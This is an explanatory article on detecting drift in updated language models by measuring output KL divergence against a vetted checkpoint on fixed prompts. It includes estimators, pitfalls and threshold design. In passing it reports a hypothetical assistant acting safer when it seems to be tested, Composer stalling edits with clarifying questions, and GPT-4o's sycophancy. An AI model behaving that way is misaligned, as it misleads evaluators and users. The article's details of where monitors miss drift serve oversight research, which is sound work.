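# Tracking Language-Model Drift with Output KL Divergence on Fixed Reference Prompts

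## What is being measured, and why the prompts are fixed

Output KL divergence on fixed reference prompts measures how far a language model has moved from an earlier version of itself. A developer or outside reviewer runs both versions on the same prompts, compares the probabilities they give to possible outputs, and summarizes the differences in one number. This number is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The technique is most useful when training continues after a safety review, because the review then describes an older model than the one in use.

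### Why a review lapses

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by adjusting the weights further on smaller, more specific material, such as example answers or ratings of the model's own responses. Evaluation normally follows fine-tuning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen before evaluation, users get the same weights that the evaluators tested, so the findings hold until the next release.

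The essay then describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights keep changing as users accept, reject and correct its suggestions. CodeBot passed its review by refusing to write malware and following secure-coding guidelines. Over six months it learns exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. Most users who push back against a refusal have an honest purpose, so a model that adapts to user satisfaction refuses less and less. It may also grow more cautious in exchanges that look like tests, in which case repeating the old tests would make it look safer than it is. Nobody attacks the system. Its safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, and nothing protects it from later updates.

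CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the essay puts continual learning at scale some way off for the most capable models. An opinion column in the business newspaper Mint, *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, also describes the weights of today's released models as static, but it cites a laboratory result that suggests how much could change. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had models write their own training notes and update their weights on them. A one-billion-parameter model that had solved none of the puzzles in a test set then solved over 70% of them.

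A run of ordinary updates can also make a review out of date. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on user interactions. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens of these interactions, turns them into reward signals, adjusts the weights, runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites and deploys it, all in about five hours. The weights are fixed between updates, but a review that takes weeks cannot keep pace. Composer also drifted in an unintended direction. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it was not penalized for code it did not write, so it began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Cursor noticed the drop in editing through monitoring and changed the reward.

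Models released on slower schedules have also changed unexpectedly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on fine-tuning methods, Lambert (2026) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that it applauded a user who claimed to be a god.

All these cases involve two models. The vetted checkpoint is the saved version that passed review. The current checkpoint is the version now in use, or about to go into use, after further training. Drift is any change in the model's output distribution relative to the vetted checkpoint, including changes that make the model more accurate.

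### What a model outputs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the text it has to respond to, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a complete response is therefore the product of the next-token probabilities at each position. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a language model this way.

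Two checkpoints with the same next-token distribution after every possible text behave identically, whatever their weights, so any difference in behavior must appear in some next-token distribution. Lambert illustrates what fine-tuning does to these distributions by giving two models the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no fine-tuning, names George W. Bush and then rambles through the governor of Florida, an executive order and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, also begins with George W. Bush, but it finishes the sentence, adds his dates in office and stops. The two responses begin with the same tokens and then differ considerably, which is one reason some users of the method measure divergence over whole responses and others at a single token.

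### KL divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes, the definition is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. Inside the sum is the log ratio, the logarithm of the probability that P gives an outcome divided by the probability that Q gives it. The log ratio is positive where P gives the outcome more probability than Q does, and negative where P gives it less. Each log ratio counts in proportion to P(x), so KL is the average log ratio over outcomes drawn from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

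Suppose only three next tokens, A, B and C, are possible after a certain prompt. The vetted checkpoint assigns them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After further training, the current checkpoint assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Next token | Vetted | Current | Term in KL(current‖vetted) | Term in KL(vetted‖current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.0912 | 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.1094 |
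| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.1386 | 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.0693 |
| Sum | | | 0.047 nats | 0.040 nats |

Individual terms can be negative, but the sum never is. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. In this notation, the average is over outputs from the first-named model. The two directions give different results, so KL is not a true mathematical distance, as Lambert notes, although practitioners often speak of "KL distance". A KL of 0.047 corresponds to a probability ratio of e^0.047, or about 1.05, so a token drawn from the current checkpoint is typically about 5% more probable under that checkpoint than under the vetted one.

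The formula does not depend on what the tokens mean. The result is 0.047 nats whether C is a cheerful greeting or the first word of a dangerous answer that the vetted checkpoint usually withheld.

### From training penalty to monitoring number

Developers first used KL divergence to keep a model close to its pretrained version during further training. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to improve the melodies and molecules that a network generated, and penalised the network's KL divergence from a fixed pretrained copy. Ziegler and colleagues did the same for a language model whose reward came from human preferences, and Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still include such a penalty in 2026. More recently, researchers have also used KL divergence to measure how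 much a model has changed. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) cites work that measures how much a checkpoint has forgotten by its expected KL divergence from the base model over a set of prompts.

### The procedure

As a monitoring method it goes like this.

1. Save the vetted checkpoint when it passes review and never change it. Fix a list of prompts, the reference set, and keep it out of all training.
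2. After each update, give every reference prompt to both checkpoints in exactly the same form, including any hidden instructions that the product places before the user's text.
3. For each prompt, compute the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions.
4. Average over the prompts, and keep the separate values as well. If one prompt in a thousand shows 5 nats and the rest show nothing, the average is only 0.005.
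5. Plot the average against the sequence of updates.
6. If it crosses a threshold that the developer chose beforehand, act: hold the update back, return to an earlier checkpoint, or repeat the review.

In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) plotted KL for small models that they fine-tuned on one task after another, but did not use it to decide when to intervene. They think KL needs further validation before anyone uses it to set intervention thresholds, and they leave automatic return to an earlier checkpoint for future work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay proposes a similar idea as regulation. Its "drift bounds" would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state and trigger a new evaluation if it went beyond. The essay doesn't specify a distance, and it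 acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed. KL is an obvious way to measure the distance, but choosing the bound is harder, and any number a developer picked today would be mostly a guess.

An old model is worth keeping for comparison because comparing each new checkpoint only with the previous one can miss drift that builds up in small steps. Suppose the model in the three-token example moves from the vetted probabilities to the current ones in five equal updates, each shifting 0.02 of probability from A to C. The KL divergence between consecutive checkpoints is then at most about 0.002 nats, so an alarm set at 0.01 nats per update would never go off. The five divergences add up to only 0.009 nats, while comparing the current model directly with the vetted checkpoint gives 0.047. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction between drift from the latest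 version and drift from one fixed reference model, and measures every final update from the fixed one.

### Why the prompts stay the same

The average divergence depends on the vetted checkpoint, the current checkpoint and the prompts. If the vetted checkpoint and the prompts stay fixed, any change in the average comes from the current checkpoint, apart from measurement noise.

If a developer draws the prompts from live traffic instead, the average divergence can change just because the mix of prompts has changed. For example, two checkpoints might differ by 0.02 nats on arithmetic questions, where both are nearly certain of the answer, and by 0.20 nats on requests for advice, where many openings are plausible. In a week when nine prompts in ten are arithmetic, the average is 0.038 nats. If the next week's prompts split evenly between the two kinds, the average is 0.11 nats, almost three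 times as high, although neither model has changed. A real change in the model can also go unnoticed in a week when most of the questions are easy.

A fixed set also allows comparison prompt by prompt. When the average KL divergence rises, the reviewer can list the prompts whose divergence has changed most since the last update and compare the two checkpoints' answers to them. This requires keeping last month's prompts. However, a fixed set can reveal drift only on the kinds of request it contains, and it does not keep up with changes in what users ask.

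### What it adds to benchmark scores

The usual check on an updated model is a benchmark, a set of test questions with known answers or an agreed way of grading. Someone has to write the answers or build the grader, and it is hard to agree on the right answer for much of what matters in a deployed assistant, such as when it should refuse or how far it should defer to a user. Computing KL divergence requires no labels. Paula and colleagues' reference examples include answers, but the calculation uses only the prompts.

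Benchmarks also lose information when they score a response as right or wrong. In the three-token example, A is the most likely token for both checkpoints, so a test that always takes the most likely token would show no change. Users usually get sampled outputs, so they would see C twice as often. KL divergence detects this shift because it compares the full distributions.

The stronger argument for the method is that it may detect changes nobody thought to test for. Cursor runs every new Composer checkpoint through its evaluation suites because the update may be worse "in unexpected ways", but a suite can only catch a decline in something it scores. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less because it monitored editing. A divergence measured on ordinary coding requests should also have risen as the model began to ask questions instead of making edits, even if nobody had guessed that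 editing was the behaviour to watch.

The divergence would also have risen for improvements. Jackson and colleagues report that real-time training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to persist in users' code and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, gains that require the model to change its outputs. A drift plot alone cannot distinguish such gains from the loss of editing. When the divergence is high, it is sensible to read both checkpoints' responses to the prompts where it is greatest and decide whether the original reviewers would have accepted the change.

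## Divergence per token and divergence per response

The three-token example compared two checkpoints at one point in a text, but users read whole responses, and two checkpoints can differ at every token. By the chain rule for KL divergence, sequence-level KL, the divergence over whole responses, is exactly a sum of token-level KLs.

### The chain rule

Take a response of only two tokens, y₁ and then y₂. Its probability is the product of two next-token probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log ratio of the response splits in two:

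ln[ P(y₁,y₂) / Q(y₁,y₂) ] = ln[ P(y₁) / Q(y₁) ] + ln[ P(y₂|y₁) / Q(y₂|y₁) ]

Sequence-level KL is the average of the left-hand side over responses that P writes. On the right, the first term averages to the token-level KL at the first position. For the second term, hold y₁ fixed for a moment. Averaging over the y₂ that P writes after it gives the token-level KL at that point in the text, and it remains only to average over the various y₁ that P might have written. Longer responses add further terms in the same way:

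KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E_P[ KL( P(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ]

E_P is an average over text from P, and every probability also depends on the prompt. Responses vary in length, so the end of a response has to count as a token. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, add an end symbol to the alphabet for this.

Learning when to stop can therefore add substantially to the divergence. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, a small Qwen model initially answered a maths problem and then kept inventing more problems until it reached the length limit. About two-thirds of the accuracy it gained from reinforcement learning came from learning to stop after its answer. If a vetted checkpoint gave the end symbol a probability of 1% at that point and the current checkpoint gave it 99%, that position would add 4.5 nats to KL(current‖vetted).

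The average has to use text from the first-named model. Suppose the three-token example continues to a second token, where the token-level KL(current‖vetted) is 0.01 nats after A, 0.02 after B and 0.50 after C. The current checkpoint writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the second position contributes 0.111 nats and the two-token total is 0.158. Averaging over text from the vetted checkpoint, which writes C half as often, would give 0.062 for the second position and 0.109 in total. That total is neither KL(current‖vetted) nor KL(vetted‖current).

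Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately take this shortcut in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. They steer a frozen model by adding vectors to its internal state, and they penalize the resulting divergence with a formula estimated once, on text from the unsteered model. They prove that the gradient of this penalty matches the gradient of the true sequence-level KL to first order when the steering is small, but offer no such guarantee for large interventions. The same restriction applies to drift monitoring, where we can't assume the drift is small because its size is what we are measuring.

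### Small differences over long responses

If the average token-level KL is 0.01 nats and a response has 300 tokens, the sequence-level KL is 3 nats. The geometric mean of the probability ratio for a single token is e^0.01, or about 1.01, which no reader would notice. For the whole response it is e³, so a response from the current checkpoint is typically about 20 times as probable under that checkpoint as under the vetted one, though the ratio varies between responses.

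*VeriCache* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured this build-up without any training. Serving software stores intermediate results that the model reuses for each new token, and compressing them to save memory slightly shifts the next-token distributions. At a temperature of 0.5, one fourfold compression method produced a divergence of about 0.023 nats per token, so the compressed model typically gave a token 98% of its original probability. Over 250 tokens the total came to about 6 nats, a factor of roughly 400 in the probability of the whole output.

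The same method severely damaged performance on coding and tool-calling tasks. A score that gives partial credit for overlapping text stayed above 75% of its uncompressed value, while the accuracy of function calls fell below 10% and hardly any code edits were in a valid format. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the accumulated divergence, which is plausible, but a large total does not by itself imply damage. A checkpoint that switched from British to American spelling would also accumulate nats over a long response. The ratio of 20 applies only to one exact string of tokens, and the vetted checkpoint may still be likely to give the same answer in other words.

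### Four quantities under one name

Papers report at least four different things as "the KL" between two models: the divergence at the first token after the prompt, the mean per token, the sum over the response, and token-level KL along text that some other model or person wrote. Suppose every response has 300 tokens. The average token-level KL is 0.2 nats at the first token, 1.8 nats at token 120, where the response commits to helping or declining, and about 0.0034 nats at each of the other 298 positions. Depending on the convention, an analyst could report any of these figures:

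| What the analyst reports | Value |
|---|---|
| First token only | 0.2 nats |
| Mean per token | 0.01 nats |
| Median over positions | 0.0034 nats |
| Sum over the response | 3.0 nats |
| The same sum with base-2 logarithms | 4.3 bits |
| The same sum with base-10 logarithms | 1.3 |

**First-token divergence** takes the least compute, since it needs only one pass of each model over the prompt and no sampled text. It also has some support as a safety signal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety-trained models diverged from their unaligned counterparts largely in the first few output tokens, where training had taught them to begin a refusal. *LookAhead Tuning* (2025) measured the KL between fine-tuned models and the original over the first few tokens of responses to harmful prompts, and treated a low value as a sign of safety.

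Training can also cause divergence much later in the response. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model writes an assessment before a token that records its decision. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades, so measuring only the first token would miss most of it. Both versions differ sharply from the base model at the first token, but only because the base model starts answering immediately. For the reasoning model in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), divergence on safety prompts stays high through both the reasoning and the answer.

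The **mean per token** averages divergence over every position, so it covers the whole response but dilutes a change at one decisive token, and longer responses dilute it more. An average over prompts dilutes a change on one prompt in the same way. If an update made responses longer by adding boilerplate on which both checkpoints agree, the mean would fall even though the model had not moved back toward the vetted checkpoint.

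The order of averaging also matters. If one response has 10 tokens with a mean KL divergence of 0.5 nats per token, and another has 990 tokens with a mean of 0.01, pooling all 1,000 tokens gives about 0.015, while averaging the two response means gives 0.255. Pooling gives most of the weight to prompts that produce long responses.

The **sum per response** is the quantity in the chain rule, and a single large change counts in full. However, the sum grows with length even when the divergence per token is constant. At 0.01 nats per token, a 30-token reply totals 0.3 nats and a 3,000-token report totals 30 nats.

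Such sums are hard to interpret without the response lengths. Amini and colleagues report 6.76 for a GPT-2 model that they fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with the instruction-following models they came from and reports values from about 8 to 474, depending on the model and the prompts. A sum of 474 nats is about 0.16 nats per token if the responses average 3,000 tokens, but about 1.6 if they average 300, which would be a drastic change at nearly every step.

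A developer can limit the effect by cutting every response at the same length. The chain rule still holds for the first k tokens alone, as a proof in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows. Token-level KL is never negative, so the truncated sum cannot exceed the full one. The truncated sum misses any drift after the cut, so a short window is unsuitable for models that reason at length before they answer.

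Many studies compute token-level KL along a fixed set of responses from another source, which saves generating new ones. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a teacher and a student model along 500 stored completions that a base model had written for harmful prompts, and averaged the two directions of KL. To check which tokens contributed to the difference, it split each common token's average KL into the part expected from the token's usual positions and a remainder. Without this split, a token that tends to come early in a response, where divergence is high, would look important because of its position.

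Other studies compute the divergence on the training data. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) did this and correlated the mean per-token KL with how much a model had forgotten. The correlation was positive on one dataset and often negative on another, and each comparison included only six models.

The drift such a figure misses depends on which model wrote the text. If the vetted checkpoint wrote it, summing the token-level KL(vetted‖current) along the text estimates the sequence-level KL in that direction, which is the main argument for keeping stored continuations. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows that one sufficiently long text from the first model in the KL gives a good approximation. But stored continuations contain only the vetted checkpoint's responses. If the current checkpoint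 has begun to answer some requests in a new way, the comparison detects the change where the new answer departs from the stored one, but doesn't measure the rest of the new answer.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) avoids this by treating the model that wrote each response as the first-named model in the divergence. Text from the base model gives the base-to-trained direction, and text from the trained model gives the trained-to-base direction. This requires twice as much text, but it is the better design when the budget allows.

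### Why figures from different papers do not compare

Even two papers that both report a mean per token may compute KL differently. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) measures KL in bits, so its figures are 1.44 times their values in nats. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses base-10 logarithms, so the KL of 0.1111 in its worked example is 0.256 nats. Both papers add a small constant to the probabilities to avoid dividing by zero, and the constants differ by a factor of 100,000.

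*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) takes the median divergence over token positions, after removing the control tokens that mark turns and reasoning sections. A median can hide changes at fewer than half the positions, including a change at the token where a response commits to helping or declining. The median may suit a study of how a model handles its own role, but it would be a poor choice for a safety monitor.

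Papers also differ in their prompts, response lengths and token sizes. A divergence of 3 nats over a passage is 0.0100 nats per token if the tokenizer splits the passage into 300 tokens, and 0.0125 if it splits it into 240. A developer who borrows an alarm threshold from a paper would have to match all of these first. It is usually easier to choose one convention, write it down and compare the model only with its own earlier measurements.

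### Which direction to measure

Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million under the vetted checkpoint and one in a hundred under the current one, and all other tokens keep their relative proportions. Treating those other tokens as one outcome,

KL(current‖vetted) = 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999999) = 0.082 nats

KL(vetted‖current) = 0.000001 · ln(0.000001/0.01) + 0.999999 · ln(0.999999/0.99) = 0.010 nats

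The same change makes KL(current‖vetted) eight times as large as KL(vetted‖current). The new token has a weight of 0.01 in KL(current‖vetted) but almost none in KL(vetted‖current), where nearly all of the 0.010 comes from the slight fall in the probability of the other tokens. If the vetted probability had been one in a billion, KL(current‖vetted) would rise to 0.151 and KL(vetted‖current) would stay at 0.010. KL(vetted‖current) therefore cannot distinguish a behaviour that used to be rare from one that was practically absent.

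For lost behaviour, the two checkpoints swap roles. If the token falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, KL(vetted‖current) is 0.082 and KL(current‖vetted) is 0.010. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the two directions similarly, as training penalties: KL(current‖vetted) discourages text that is unlikely under the reference model, and KL(vetted‖current) penalizes giving too little probability to text that the reference model supports. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* argues that forgotten skills are often the greater worry in fine-tuning, which would favour KL(vetted‖current). A safety reviewer has at least as much reason to worry about new conduct, which KL(current‖vetted) measures better, although it needs fresh text from every new checkpoint. If a report gives one direction without naming it, readers cannot tell which kind of change the figure would have caught.

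A KL divergence is infinite if the first model gives nonzero probability to an outcome to which the second gives zero, because the log ratio then divides by zero. By the chain rule, one such token anywhere in a possible response makes the sequence-level KL infinite too. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states the chain rule in a form that allows for infinite values.

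The softmax, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, can return exactly zero in practice, although in theory it never does. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite KL values for a small model, Pythia-160M, because very small probabilities underflowed to zero in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Computing the log probabilities directly from the raw scores avoids most of this underflow.

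Truncated sampling deliberately sets some token probabilities to zero. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes the common methods. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the three-token example, top-p with p = 0.9 drops C for the vetted checkpoint, because A and B already reach 0.9, but keeps C for the current checkpoint, where A and B reach only 0.8. KL(current‖vetted) is then infinite and KL(vetted‖current) is 0.227 nats, although both were below 0.05 nats before truncation. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-$k$ Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) describes the same asymmetry for attention weights inside a model, where the KL from the full distribution to the truncated one is infinite and the reverse is finite.

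Each workaround has a drawback. Some analysts keep only the top-k probabilities that a serving system logs and rescale them to sum to one, but *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) warns that divergences computed this way can spike when the two lists share few tokens. Adding a small constant removes the infinities but shrinks the contribution of rare events. With the constant of 0.001 that *Alignment Revisited* adds to the denominator, the divergence for the rise from one in a million to one in a hundred falls from 0.082 to 0.012 nats.

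*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For the same rise, it is about 0.0035 nats, and it would be almost the same if the token had started at one in a billion. For drift monitoring, the untruncated KL in both directions is preferable when the developer has the complete distributions.

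### Reasoning traces, conversations and tools

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before the answer. Kini and colleagues use the chain rule to split the total divergence into the divergence between the traces and the average divergence between the answers, given a trace from the current checkpoint. A change in how the model reasons can therefore produce a large total even if both checkpoints would draw the same answer from any given trace. Traces are usually longer than answers, so small differences per token can add up to more.

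Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not limit how far the trace can diverge. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* proves that under such training a model's KL divergence from ordinary human language, over trace and answer together, has no upper bound, whereas under supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples it does. The paper measures divergence from human language rather than from a vetted checkpoint, but in both cases the reward ignores the wording of the trace.

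A developer who cares about answers might report the answer part separately, but that figure can mislead. Suppose the current checkpoint has begun to write traces that argue for complying with harmful requests. Given such a trace, the vetted checkpoint might also comply, so the answer part could be close to zero even though the answers users receive have changed completely. The divergence between the answers alone, ignoring the traces, would show this change and never exceeds the total, but computing it exactly requires summing the probabilities of every trace that could lead to each answer. A workable compromise is to report the trace and answer parts side by side and sample answers from both checkpoints.

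In a conversation, only the tokens that the model writes contribute to the KL divergence, provided that the user and any tools would respond in the same way to the same history. Their responses then have a log ratio of zero. Ten replies of 300 tokens at 0.01 nats per token therefore come to 30 nats. This sum holds only if the first-named model generates the replies as the conversation proceeds. A stored transcript contains the replies of the checkpoint that wrote it, so by the fifth turn the other checkpoint may be responding to a conversation it would never have reached.

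Per-token averages are especially unreliable for tool calls, because one token can change what a command does. Yao and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete log files that loses the word "logs". In a long agent run, the per-token mean gives that word the same weight as a comma. It makes sense to report the KL on tool-call tokens separately from the KL on the surrounding prose.

### Temperature, templates and tokenizers

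Serving software usually divides a model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the tokens that were already likely. In the three-token example, KL(current‖vetted) is 0.047 nats at a temperature of 1 and 0.097 at 0.5. The divergence falls toward zero as the temperature approaches zero, because both checkpoints then always output A. If their most likely tokens differed, it would grow without limit.

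The developer can measure divergence at the product's own temperature, which describes what users receive, or at a temperature of 1, which describes the model's own probabilities. Either works if it never changes, but the developer should sample and score the text at the same temperature. Text sampled at 0.6 and scored at 1 comes from a narrower distribution than the one being compared, so the chain rule no longer holds for it.

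Chat models receive a conversation inside a template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The layout affects predictions even when the words and weights stay the same. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* measures this effect by presenting the same text to one model as the assistant's, the user's and the system's words in turn, and computing the KL divergence between the resulting next-token distributions.

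If an update brings a new template, the developer therefore has to choose which template to give each checkpoint. Giving each its own template measures the change in the product. Giving both the old template isolates the effect of the weights, but the current checkpoint no longer sees that format in training. Running the vetted checkpoint under both templates shows how much of the change comes from the template. Removing the control tokens before computing the KL, as that study did, prevents a new marker from dominating the result, but it also hides any change in when the model ends its turn or starts to reason.

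A changed tokenizer is a more serious problem. Token-level KL requires both models to have the same vocabulary, and Amini and colleagues define the sequence-level version only for models with a common alphabet. If an update adds even a few tokens, the vetted checkpoint gives them zero probability, so KL(current‖vetted) is infinite wherever the current checkpoint gives any of them nonzero probability. If the update replaces the whole vocabulary, the two checkpoints' predictions are not comparable at any position.

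Comparing whole responses as strings of characters would still make sense in principle. But several token sequences can often produce the same string, so the string's exact probability is the sum of their probabilities. A developer who replaces the tokenizer would probably do better to review the new model from scratch and save it as a new vetted checkpoint.

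## Estimating the divergence from samples

Token-level KL has one term per vocabulary token, and a computer can add up 50,000 or so terms almost instantly. Sequence-level KL has one term per possible response, and a 50,000-token vocabulary allows about 10¹⁴¹⁰ responses of 300 tokens alone. The chain rule doesn't reduce the work, because it still requires averaging token-level KL over every text the first-named model might write. An exact answer would take 50,000 runs of each model for the second position and 2.5 billion for the third. Amini and colleagues note that efficient exact methods exist for some very simple language models, such as deterministic finite-state automata, but not for neural ones.

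Analysts therefore estimate the KL from samples. They draw responses from P, the first-named model, score each one under both P and the other model, Q, and average a quantity computed from the scores. An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true KL. Its variance measures how widely the estimates scatter across repetitions, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance. In the formulas below, y is a response drawn from P, and s is its log ratio, ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

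### The plain average log ratio

The average of s over n sampled responses is an unbiased estimate of the KL:

KL(P‖Q) ≈ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

This estimate needs only each response's probability under the two models, but it is noisy. In the three-token example, where KL(current‖vetted) is 0.047 nats, a draw from the current checkpoint has a log ratio of −0.182 with probability 0.5, 0 with probability 0.3 and 0.693 with probability 0.2. The average of ten draws is negative about 36% of the time, although KL itself never is. A developer should record negative estimates unchanged, because rounding them up to zero would make an unchanged model appear to drift.

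For small shifts, the variance of the log ratio s = log(P(y)/Q(y)) is about twice the KL. The inverse ratio Q(y)/P(y) averages exactly 1 over text from P, provided that P can produce every text that Q can, because the probabilities under Q add up to 1. This ratio equals e^(−s), which is about 1 − s + s²/2 when s is small, so the average of s must be about half the average of s². The average of s is the KL, so the average of s² is about 2·KL. Subtracting KL² to get the variance changes this little.

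A simulation in Schulman's (2020) blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* fits this rule. It compared two normal distributions of equal width. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of one log ratio was 20 times the KL, so the variance was 0.01. When the true KL was 0.5, the standard deviation was twice the KL, so the variance was 1.

### Two estimators that are never negative

Schulman's post presents two alternatives. One, suggested by the approximation above, is **half the squared log ratio**, s²/2. It is never negative, and at a KL of 0.005 it cut the standard deviation from 20 times the KL to 1.42 times, but it is biased. For bell curves of equal width its average is KL + KL²/2, so it overshoots by 0.25% at 0.005 nats and by 25% at 0.5 nats, in line with Schulman's results. The bias is far worse on whole responses, where the formula gives 29.6 nats for a sequence-level KL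 of 6.76.

Taking more samples does not remove the squared estimator's bias. Tang and Munos (2025) found in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that half the squared log ratio had lower error than the plain average on small samples, but that its error stopped falling as the sample grew. The bias can be positive or negative. In the three-token example, the squared estimator converges to 0.056 nats for KL(current‖vetted), which is 19% too high, and to 0.034 nats for KL(vetted‖current), which is 15% too low.

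The other alternative adds a **control variate**, a term whose average is known to be zero and which tends to cancel part of the noise:

s + e^(−s) − 1

The added part, e^(−s) − 1, is the ratio Q(y)/P(y) minus 1, which averages zero, so the estimator stays unbiased. It is also never negative, because e^(−s) is always at least 1 − s. In the three-token example, a single draw from the current checkpoint gives these values:

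| Estimator | A | B | C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log ratio | −0.182 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.047 | 0.332 |
| Half the squared log ratio | 0.017 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
| With control variate | 0.018 | 0 | 0.193 | 0.047 | 0.073 |

The control variate loses most of its advantage as the models diverge. In Schulman's simulation at 0.5 nats, its standard deviation was 1.7 times the KL, compared with 2 times for the plain log ratio. At larger divergences it can fail badly. Suppose Q gives some response a probability of one in a hundred and P gives it one in a million. The ratio Q(y)/P(y) is then 10,000, and the response contributes 0.01 to the ratio's average of 1. Almost every batch of 4,000 samples from P will miss the response, and the estimate will be about 0.01 nats too low. A batch that contains it once will give an estimate about 2.5 nats too high.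 When the estimate is of KL(current‖vetted), the responses that cause this error are ones the vetted model gave much more often than the current model does.

It is safer to apply the formula at each token and add the results. The chain rule keeps the sum unbiased, and the ratio for a single token is usually much closer to 1 than the ratio for a whole response.

### The Rao-Blackwellized estimator

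Amini and colleagues propose a different way to reduce the noise. P still writes the responses, but at each position the analyst replaces the sampled token's log ratio with the exact token-level KL, summed over the whole vocabulary:

KL(P‖Q) ≈ average over responses of Σₜ KL( P(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

The name comes from the Rao–Blackwell theorem, which is about replacing a random quantity with its average given what is already known. The estimator is unbiased by the chain rule, and it is never negative because no token-level KL is negative. It adds little computation because a model already computes the full next-token distribution before sampling each token. However, it requires full distributions from both models, and at 32-bit precision the distributions for one 300-token response over a 100,000-token vocabulary take 120 megabytes per model. In practice, it's easier to run both models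 side by side than to store the distributions.

For a single position, it is easy to show that the replacement never adds variance. Fix the text so far. The next token is random, so its log ratio is random too, and the average of that log ratio over the tokens P might write is the token-level KL. A sampled log ratio is therefore the token-level KL plus noise that averages zero. Since the noise averages zero after every possible text, it is uncorrelated with the token-level KL, and the variances add:

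Var(sampled log ratio) = Var(token-level KL) + Var(noise)

The token-level KL still varies, because P writes different texts on different occasions, but removing the noise can only lower the variance.

Amini and colleagues state a theorem extending this to the sum over a whole response. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the theorem does not hold in general. Vieira and Cotterell co-wrote both papers. The noise in one token is uncorrelated with anything before it, but it can be correlated with later divergence because the token affects which text follows.

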